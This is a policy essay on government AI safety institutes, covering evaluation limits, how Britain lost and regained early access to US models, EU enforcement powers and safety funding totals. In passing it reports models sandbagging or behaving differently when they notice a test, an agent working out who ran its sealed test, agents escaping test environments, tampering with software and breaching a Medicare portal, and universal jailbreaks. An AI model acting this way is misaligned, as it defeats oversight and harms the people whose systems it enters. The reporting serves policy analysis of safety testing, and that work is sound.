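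The larger worry is that a model can fail a test for many reasons. The testers may have lacked skill or time, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. The AI Security Institute confirmed that some models can sandbag when told to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning about doing so unprompted, though in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The search relied largely on what models wrote down as they worked, so the institute accepted that it might have missed sandbagging that left no written trace. Testers also do not fully control what a model knows about its situation. In April 2026 the institute reported that an agent in a sealed test environment had worked out which organisation was running it, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together some of the institute's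 research activities.

Evaluators concede much of this. In the Trends Report, the British institute wrote that it might be underestimating the limits of what models can do, because it often could not retrain them, did not use the maximum computing power and did not always build a custom scaffold. Evaluators reply that they can still argue that a model lacks a capability, even if no single test proves it. In November 2024 the institute published a template for an "inability" argument, part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. An evaluator might argue that an attack on a hospital requires certain skills, that competent people tried hard to elicit them from the model, and that the model failed even at much easier versions of the tasks. The weak premise is that people tried hard enough. The institute has worked on that too, with a protocol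 for elicitation experiments in July 2025 and later a contest between ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

The inability argument largely no longer applies to hacking by frontier models. In late 2023, the best of these models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, so it was easy to show that they failed by a wide margin. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. A developer who wants to call such a model safe has to rely on its safeguards. Testers check safeguards by red teaming, where a failure to break in is especially hard to interpret. The inability argument is still useful for weaker models and more distant dangers.

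Evaluators can give Belmar a better reply by estimating how long it has to prepare. A minister needs that estimate and seldom needs proof that a model lacks an ability. Britain's AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of an ability and criminals being able to use it. In July 2026 the institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. So when a well-guarded frontier model first passes the hospital tasks, Belmar can expect a downloadable model with similar skills, whose safeguards anyone can remove, in perhaps half a year. The engineers can use this to estimate when the old software has to be gone, without showing that any model is harmless.

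### Telling the people who decide

Finally, the team must report its results, which requires people who can write for a minister without hiding the uncertainty. INESIA wants evaluators to state the limits of their work. The Canadian institute argued in a 2026 paper for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, while withholding sensitive material such as jailbreaks and chemical or biological test data. Singapore's institute addressed how to test a whole system as people would use it, not just the model inside. Belmar's minister would benefit from a single page that gives the result and its range, how hard the engineers tried, what they left out, and when they expect a new model to make the result obsolete.

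The British institute reports to several audiences, and wrote its Trends Report for the public. The report drew on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. On simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to obtain money and computers and copy itself onto them, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025. The institute also found "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply one for one system, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute doesn't identify either system. Safeguards had improved where companies put effort into them, but more capable models were hardly better defended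 than others.

This showed the public the general trend, but the institute again left out the names of models and companies. Its later work is often more specific. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling faster than before. The New York Times reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled person would need. In September the institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered without permission with software that others rely on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

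The AI Security Institute tells developers directly about flaws in their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. On 12 October 2026, the institute published guidance for developers as a group, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. An evaluation in the last weeks before release therefore comes too late for a danger that arises inside the company during training. The guidance sets out the practices and controls the institute considers most urgent. It is voluntary, though the institute hopes the resulting good practice will later inform formal standards.

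Ministers have used the results at least twice in 2026. In April the institute tested Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public for fear of its hacking skills. Six days after Anthropic announced the model, the institute published its findings, which showed a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. On 15 April the technology secretary and the security minister told business leaders in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that the threat they faced was changing. Computer Weekly reported that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, cited the institute's test of Mythos. The time from test to warning was about the longest that Belmar's minister could reasonably be asked to wait.

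On 29 November, the institute's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that, on the present path, AI's abilities might outrun people's "ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

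Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. He called for a "line in the sand" and set out four principles for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027: human control, transparency from developers, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) urged other nations to rally behind the principle of human control. The letter clearly influenced what a head of government said in public, which most test reports do not. But the passages he read were expert judgements about a trend, which no test score could have established. The institute was also one influence among several, since Burnham had been hearing similar worries from the companies and cited a sharp rise in reported AI-assisted cyberattacks.

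One of the directors' doubts was lost when their letter was reported. They had written that it was highly uncertain how far AI could go in building better AI without people. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), published by an MP who questioned him, shows that Burnham followed that passage with his own remark that the prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed the remark to the institute's letter. A testing team cannot prevent such errors, but it can state the uncertainty in the same sentence as the finding. The directors did this in their conclusion, and Burnham read it out with its doubts intact.

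### Eight institutes compared

Few governments have a team that could do all of this. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear safety remit and no regulatory powers, and described evaluations as central to the institutes' work. They knew less about the institutes then forming in Canada, France and Singapore. The table combines their account of remits in October 2024 with later work.

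| Institute | Remit | Tests and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Risks to national security and public safety | Trends Report, December 2025; Mythos, April 2026; GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| US | Voluntary testing for national security risks; standards | With the UK: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024; o1, December 2024; Kimi K3, July 2026. Draft guidance on uplift, November 2026 |
| Japan | Evaluations and standards (2024) | Network's joint guide, July 2026 |
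| Singapore | Research (2024) | Paper on testing whole systems, 2026 |
| Canada | Evaluations (2024) | Paper on what evaluators should disclose, 2026 |
| France | Evaluations, research and innovation (2024) | INESIA's paper on priorities, 2026 |
| South Korea | Safety research, testing or guidance, as defined in the Seoul annex (2024) | Network's joint guide, July 2026 |
| Australia | Testing, advice to regulators, international rules | Tests with partners from its first month, 2026 |

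The British AI Security Institute had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now reports over 100 technical staff. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen people at the American institute in October 2024, and it was still the smaller of the two in May 2026. Australia's institute is the newest, and in *AI Safety Forum* in 2026, Charlton, the assistant minister responsible, described it as "a national testing capability". He named its head and its new research lead and mentioned colleagues from the British institute and Google DeepMind, but gave no staff total. He also reported no test results, so Australia's claim rests for now on its hires and its agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share methods.

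Headcount is a poor measure of capacity. A dozen people who specialise in one danger may learn more about it than forty who cover everything, and the American institute, though small, took part in two joint pre-release tests of models in late 2024. Published results for named models are better evidence, because outsiders can compare them with how the models later behave. A paper on method shows that a team understands testing, but not that it can do it. Institutes may have good reasons not to publish their results, however. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

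INESIA's most practical suggestion for a small institute is to begin with light tests and go deeper only where they show signs of danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly hopes that automated tests could identify worrying models before anyone pays for a full assessment. This saves money, but light tests make little effort to draw out what a model can do, so they may miss one that would have done much better with two weeks of work. A team that adopts the method should set a low bar for further testing and record a blank result as "not found yet". Belmar's engineers could run the ready-made cyber tests in Inspect within days, and build their imitation hospital only if the model did better than the last one.

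## Access and authority: whether testing without legal power counts

Belmar's engineers cannot test a model that they cannot get hold of. In the autumn of 2026, Britain's testers had the same difficulty with at least one of the most capable models in the world. The AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on the companies' goodwill, and changing that would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. A sceptic could therefore argue that Britain has less capability than it seems to have:

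1. A government can assess only the models it can examine.
2. Whoever grants access voluntarily can withdraw it.
3. Therefore, an institute that relies on voluntary access has its capability only on loan.

The argument would apply equally to the American and Japanese institutes, which also had no regulatory powers when Araujo and colleagues surveyed them in 2024.

### Learning about a model without examining it

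The claim that a government can assess only what it can examine is too strong. Officials can read the developer's safety report, ask an ally that has tested the model, watch what criminals do with it after release, or find out which of their own hospitals use it. But none of this lets them check what the developer has told them, so a more defensible claim is that a government can check a developer's account of a model only if it can examine the model. This narrower claim is enough for the sceptic's argument, because Sunak founded the British institute to do that checking.

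Access also varies in degree, and an ordinary customer such as Belmar has the least. Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside tester to examine a model before its release, which gives the developer time to fix what the tester finds. It may also include a version of the model without safeguards. Some models are never sold to the public, and a tester needs the company's permission for any access to them.

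### How Britain lost and regained early access

In an interview Reuters published on 3 August 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. He said no other country except the United States had such access.

In June, the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). The British asked for an exemption, but White House officials saw "zero chance" of one, Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. American officials continued to control access after the restrictions ended. In July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described the administration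 as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 1 September, four weeks after Narayan's interview appeared, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences with relaxed safeguards. Only approved American organisations could use it. The Financial Times reported that the British institute had not received it for testing, and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access, including to partners abroad, "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office said the institute was still collaborating closely with companies, including Anthropic, but did not mention Mythos 5.1.

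A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The US official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not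 reply.

The official's explanation does not fully fit the events. The British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most advanced model, before its release on 3 September. Its director, Henry de Zoete, pointed this out when he acknowledged that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, according to Koopman's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (2026). He added that the institute still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers". Either US agencies had already finished with Astra, or the policy did not cover every frontier model.

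It is also unclear what OpenAI held back, if anything. On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these launches, but neither company had confirmed this.

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph attributed the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

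Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but Politico had written that it asked them to. None of these accounts mentions a legal order. The difference between an order and a request may have mattered little to Anthropic, because the same government had cut off the company's foreign users three months earlier.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's story and The Telegraph's. It was longer for at least one model, Mythos 5.1, which by 11 October had been in use for 40 days without a British test.

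### What the testers could not do meanwhile

During the dispute, the institute could not examine Mythos 5.1. It could pay for access to other new models once they were on sale, but that was too late to report a flaw before release. Ministers had drawn on the institute's tests of the original Mythos when they warned businesses in April, but in September they had no British findings about its successor. Any new warning would have had to rely on what Anthropic or the Americans told them.

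The loss was smaller than it might have been. The institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests until about the end of September after its own accident in July, so it could not have run them all on Mythos 5.1 anyway. Anthropic also supplied the model only to vetted American organisations, so British criminals were unlikely to have it. But a foreign state might steal it. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from taking their models.

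The dispute confirms that voluntary access can end without notice, and it shows that someone other than the company can end it. Sunak's plan depended on the developers' goodwill, but nobody reported in September that OpenAI or Anthropic no longer wanted to work with the British. The objection came from the government of the United States, where both companies are based.

### American testers also work by agreement

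The US government's centre, CAISI, gets early access to examine models through voluntary agreements rather than a testing law. It signed three agreements in May and has updated versions of its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May, the administration was considering whether to require clearance for new models before release.

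On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. They include internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and the White House is considering whether to make them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Private audits may well improve a company's safety work, but they don't give government testers access to the model.

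Even so, the US government's access is much more secure than the UK government's. It can restrict a company's exports, as it did in June, and companies with their offices and staff in the United States have good reason to grant its requests. Its position is like that of the invented country Arden, but with some engineers added.

The American arrangement also has a weakness that a right of access would not fix. PBS News covered concerns about CAISI's independence after its staff began reporting informally to a White House office. A testing team with access to every model it requests may still be unable to publish a result that embarrasses the government.

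### What the European Commission can demand

In the European Union, a developer cannot lawfully refuse access just because it would rather not give it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, those that can do many kinds of task. The Next Web announced the change in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Act sets out the powers in four articles:

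- Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that a developer has to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether the developer is following the rules.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the work.
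- Under Article 93, it can request that the developer comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include breaking the rules deliberately or through negligence, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a measure requested under Article 93.

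The 3% limit is the higher of the two for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million for refusing access to the Commission's testers.

So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. By mid-October, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Any fine or restriction would probably come much later.

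The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The British institute does its most distinctive work at this stage. Some lawyers argue that the exemption also covers the incidents the Commission has been asking about. The Commission's clearest rights therefore concern models already on the market, while British testers have often seen models before release without any legal right to do so. A right to evaluate is also of little use without evaluators, as in Corvia, though Article 92 lets the Commission bring in outside ones.

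If Britain had had a law in September banning the sale of any frontier model its institute had not tested, the law would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not selling that model in Britain. It would have had more force with Opus 5.5. Anthropic would have had to choose between its British customers and the White House's request, and might have launched the model later in Britain. A government's legal power over a foreign developer depends on how much the developer wants to sell there, so the EU is in a far stronger position than Belmar.

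Legal powers can disappear too. Biden ordered companies to disclose safety data, but his successor revoked the order. Repealing a law, though, usually takes a parliament months and happens in public, so testers would have at least some warning. By contrast, the British institute never received access to Mythos 5.1, and the public explanation came more than three weeks later.

### The Medicare breach and the right to be told

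In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The power to test models would not have solved this problem. Australian officials might have learned from a good evaluation that such agents sometimes enter systems without permission. But they could only have learned that one had entered the Medicare portal in June if their own security staff had noticed or somebody at OpenAI had told them.

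Even without testers, officials could have used a prompt report to close the portal, find out whose records were exposed and look for the same weakness in other systems. Corvia, which has a strict law and no engineers, would probably gain more from a duty to report incidents than from its four-hundred-page safety reports, because a break-in at a named portal takes much less expertise to understand. Australia's new institute gives the country testers, but if developers have no duty to report, the government could be just as late to learn of the next break-in.

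Governments disagree about who should have to report. President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. That would help the US government, but the Australian government would still depend on someone passing the information on. In Britain, Narayan planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the rules on how companies running critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches, Butcher writes. This puts the duty on the victim, who may not have detected the intrusion or may not know that an AI agent carried it out.

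Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the models with the most far-reaching risks to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer might argue that a break-in with minor direct effects is not serious enough to report, but if it exposed patients' data, the Commission could reply that it breached their fundamental rights.

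Any such duty begins only when the person who must report finds out what happened, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly could report months late and still comply with the law.

### What cooperation may add

Defenders of the voluntary system reply that companies may share more with a partner than with an inspector. The AI Security Institute says it tests systems before release and works with leading companies to make those systems safer. A company facing an inspector has reason to share only what its lawyers say the law requires. One that trusts its testers might also let its engineers discuss an unfinished model with them, or lend them a version without safeguards. Such early contact matters more if, as the institute warned in October, dangers now arise while companies are still developing their models.

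Britain's record partly supports this reply. Without power to compel anyone, the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities before release and gained the wide access that Narayan described. But nobody can yet compare this voluntary system with a compulsory one of similar skill, because the Commission has had its powers for only four months. The companies may also have cooperated partly to avoid a law, in which case the possibility of compulsion helped. In August, Narayan said Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public enough.

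Voluntary access may also make testers cautious, because they need the company to invite them back. The institute did not name models or companies in its Trends Report, which spared companies with weaker results embarrassment, though it may have had other reasons. It has since been blunter. In September, while its access was in doubt, it published unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra.

A government could combine the two systems, working with companies by agreement and using a legal power only when one refuses. The EU's AI Act allows this, since the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting access to a model. Such a law would give Britain useful protection if a company changed its mind about cooperating, but much weaker protection against another request from the White House.

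Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest the institute should also do more work that needs no privileged access. For instance, it could help British firms that check AI systems become trusted suppliers, or develop ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think it could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Such work would give the institute more to do the next time its access is interrupted. It would not replace early testing, though, because it would not let a minister check a developer's account of a new model.

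### Models that need no permission

The other reply to the sceptic is that Belmar's engineers can test open-weight models without asking anyone. They can also retrain these models and remove their safeguards, which even the British institute often cannot do with a closed model. No government can end this access with a telephone call, because nobody can recall every copy of a released model.

How far open models make up for losing access to closed ones depends on how far behind they are. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so if the lag holds, a downloadable model with similar hacking skills should appear roughly between January and April 2027. A British team that had no access to Mythos 5.1 could then study much the same abilities, and more thoroughly.

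The estimate covers only hacking, and the lag may differ for biology or for a model's tendency to evade oversight. Belmar would also still depend on developers, who could keep their next model closed, although it would keep the models it had already downloaded. As the lag shrinks, a government can learn more without anyone's permission but has less time to act on what it learns.

If the British institute lost early access again, its work on hacking would mostly lose time. It would keep its engineers, software and cyber ranges, and within about half a year it would probably have a comparable open-weight model to test. A long exclusion would do more damage, because people who took a large pay cut to work on the newest models would have less reason to stay. Even a short one can leave the government without a warning in the months when it would be most useful, since criminals can download the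 open-weight model on the same day as the testers.

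## Safety research funding: what is counted and what it buys

On 24 October 2026, the British government promised more money for AI testing, less than two weeks after The Telegraph reported that British testers could again have early access to American models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, alongside funding for other projects, including a biosecurity laboratory and chip design. There were soon at least five different totals for the whole effort: £415 million, £500 million, about £600 million, £621 million and more than £700 million.

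Totals for safety research funding differ mainly because they cover different things. The governments that planned this funding at Bletchley did not define what should count, so each can pick the total that suits it.

### Five kinds of spending

Running a testing institute adds most directly to a government's own knowledge. Within days, officials can use whatever the institute's engineers learn about a model, including findings too dangerous to publish. Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year.

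Grants to outside researchers buy knowledge for everyone. A professor who finds a better way to detect a deceptive model will normally publish it, and officials in Belmar can read about it as soon as officials in London. The government that paid gains something extra only if its own staff follow the work closely. The institute's first grant fund under its present name was a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on problems such as AI misuse and the failure of critical systems, according to Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security*. It offered up to £200,000 per project, as SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reported.

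Computing power is easy to overcount. The institute has priority access to a national computing programme that other researchers also use. It advertises this as access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, nearly 23 times its annual funding, but that figure is the cost of the whole programme. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the institute until 2026, also had a £1 billion commitment to expand the same national resource twentyfold, according to its last annual report, DSIT (2026). Adding the two figures would probably count some of the machines twice.

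Cyber and biological defence protects people from attacks that AI could make easier. Some of this work is research. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, for example, brings universities together with the intelligence agencies and the institute, and started with £8.22 million of government money, Brian Sims reported in Security Matters. Much of the rest is practical work, such as finding weak points in hospital networks, from which a government learns very little about AI models. This practical work isn't safety research, but it still belongs to national safety capability because preparing for an attack is one way of acting on a risk.

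The last kind is general AI research labelled as safety research. The UK government is offering up to £60 million over six years for two university laboratories that are meant to make AI cheaper, more reliable and easier to use. An AI system that fails less often is safer in one sense, so an official using a broad definition could count the whole sum. A useful test is whether anyone would pay for the work if nobody worried about the risks of AI. Businesses would still want cheap and reliable AI, so the laboratories' funding should not count under this test. The laboratories may still help indirectly, since each has £2 million to recruit at least ten doctoral students, some of whom could later work for the institute. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to a release republished by UKPOL,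 and the same test excludes most of that money.

### Announced, budgeted and spent

Funding figures also differ in how firm they are. A sum may be announced, meaning that a minister has named it in public; budgeted, meaning that the government has assigned it to a public body for particular years; or spent, meaning that the body's accounts show the money has been paid out.

The institute's main government grant is £240 million, a figure that has been published three times. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it in June 2025 as part of a £2 billion plan for AI. The UK government later listed it among the allocations from the research budget, and DSIT gave it again in July 2026 as "continued investment". These are almost certainly the same money, so adding them up to £720 million would count the grant three times. The grant covers the four financial years from April 2026, which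 makes £60 million a year. If that pays for the same things as the £66 million the institute reported, its funding fell slightly even before inflation.

In 2024–25, DSIT spent £735.5 million less than its estimate, according to the National Audit Office (NAO, 2025). That amount would have funded the institute for 11 years, though the underspend may have had nothing to do with the institute. The institute's own spending is hard to trace, and DSIT's overview of the £15.5 billion it spent in 2025–26 doesn't list it separately.

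The money has since become harder to trace. In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT, and members of the House of Lords asked what would happen to science funding in the meantime, Computer Weekly reported. One of them, Lionel Tarassenko, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, which he called "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", and wanted an assurance that the institute would keep up its momentum. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, so anyone tracking the £240 million will have to follow it from one set of accounts to another.

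The bill that a U.S. House committee advanced in June would authorize funding for the American testing center, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

The table sorts the main British figures by kind and by how firm they are, leaving aside the October package.

| Kind of spending | Example | Sum and period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | AI Security Institute | £240 million, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Budgeted |
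| Grants | Challenge Fund | £5 million, no period given | Announced |
| Grants | Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million, partly from companies and charities | Awarded |
| Computing power | Expansion of the AI Research Resource | £1 billion, no period given | Announced |
| Defence | Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22 million, initial funding | Announced |
| Defence | Government Cyber Action Plan | £210 million, no period given | Announced |
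| General AI research | Two university laboratories | Up to £60 million over six years | Announced |
| General AI research | UKRI's AI programme | £1.6 billion, 2026 to 2030 | Budgeted |

Nothing in the table counts as spent. Even the grants are only awards, which researchers will draw on as their projects go along.

### One package, five totals

The £415 million in the October package is the sum of four security programmes in the Treasury's list:

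- £165 million for biosecurity;
- £120 million for the institute, or about $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*;
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure;
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents to improve the country's defences.

The £165 million already includes the £100 million for the new biosecurity laboratory. The other £65 million will pay for tracking dangerous pathogens and developing medical countermeasures.

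EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added £206 million from other lines to the £415 million to reach £621 million, and noted that the government had never presented this as a total. The extra lines include £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies, another £60 million for research and procurement, and £18 million for a chip-design academy. This spending may benefit the economy but would do little to help determine whether a model is dangerous. Reuters and Sky News rounded the package to about £600 million, and Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, used a similar figure.

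Four days later, the chancellor, John Healey, presented his Budget, which added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the whole package at more than £700 million, but adding these two items to £621 million gives only £685 million. The Treasury had also promised £10 million a year for research on AI and jobs. Two years of that funding would bring the total to £705 million, though some of it may overlap with the £23 million already listed for a new AI Economics Institute.

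The prime minister's figure is the hardest to explain. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office wrote that the Budget had provided "another £500 million" for tests of frontier models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for the security of local public services such as schools and hospitals. The closest match is £479 million, the total for the four security programmes and the two Budget items. But that total includes £165 million for biosecurity, which the office did not mention. Without it, the total is £314 million, too little to round to £500 million. The office most likely rounded £479 million and shortened the list, but this is an inference from the arithmetic.

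His office also mentioned £200 million from "the last Spending Review" without saying what it was for. The figure could refer to the institute's £240 million or the cyber plan's £210 million, but it doesn't exactly match either.

So the answer to "how much for AI safety?" depends on what the person asking wants to count:

| What counts | Items added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models and studying their risks | AI Security Institute, £120 million | £120 million |
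| Detecting AI agents that get out of control | National Agentic Security Unit, £40 million | £160 million |
| Defending against attacks that AI could make easier | Biosecurity, £165 million; infrastructure, £70 million; Cyber Shield, £60 million; public services, £24 million | £479 million |
| Everything with "AI" in its description | Investment, procurement, chips, skills and other lines, £206 million | £685 million |

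The largest total is nearly six times the smallest. The fairest figure for a government's ability to find out about AI is £160 million. That figure should include the new unit, because the unit might notice a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal. A figure of £479 million could be defended as a measure of all national safety capability, including preparation, but £685 million is hard to defend as a figure for safety.

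Comparisons between countries have the same problem. If Belmar spent £20 million a year on its forty engineers and their computers, while Corvia spent £200 million on hospital cyber security and called it AI safety, a ranking of safety budgets would show Corvia spending ten times as much, even though it could not test a model.

The Treasury's line on the £120 million for the institute also gives no period, and without one nobody can judge the sum. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's funding from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it all came in one year, the institute would have £180 million that year and £60 million the next, and could hardly use the extra money to hire permanent staff. The institute will also have more to do, because the Treasury wants it to develop technical standards as well as test models, and the prime minister has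 since offered its expertise to other countries.

None of these totals includes what companies are giving. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million between them, twice what the government is putting in. EconoTimes reports that they will provide this in resources and services, such as computing, model credits and technical support, rather than cash. The companies set the price of their own credits, so the help may cost them much less than its face value. The laboratory will also rely heavily on these two American suppliers, whose models Washington kept from British testers in September, although the Treasury presented its package as a way to depend less on other countries.

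### What the Alignment Project is paying for

The Alignment Project is the AI Security Institute's largest grant programme. It funds alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The fund started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

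The UK, Canada and Australia, three of the Network's ten members, back the fund, as do Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities. The institute specified OpenAI's share but no other backer's, so readers cannot tell from its figures how much of the £27 million is public money. If the three countries each listed the whole fund as part of their national effort, an international total would count the £27 million three times, as £81 million.

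The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usability of the results and the team's ability. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty applications, or about one in 13, won grants. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged roughly £450,000. At the launch, the UK government had also offered up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon, and the institute's own alignment researchers can advise the grantees.

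LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building Scientist AI, one of three projects the institute described in detail. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero is training the checking part to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone or pursue aims of its own. The system also tracks the sources of its information to help it tell fact from opinion.

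Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of rules and incentives to study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and what designers could achieve by making a system forget certain things, which is not possible with a human employee.

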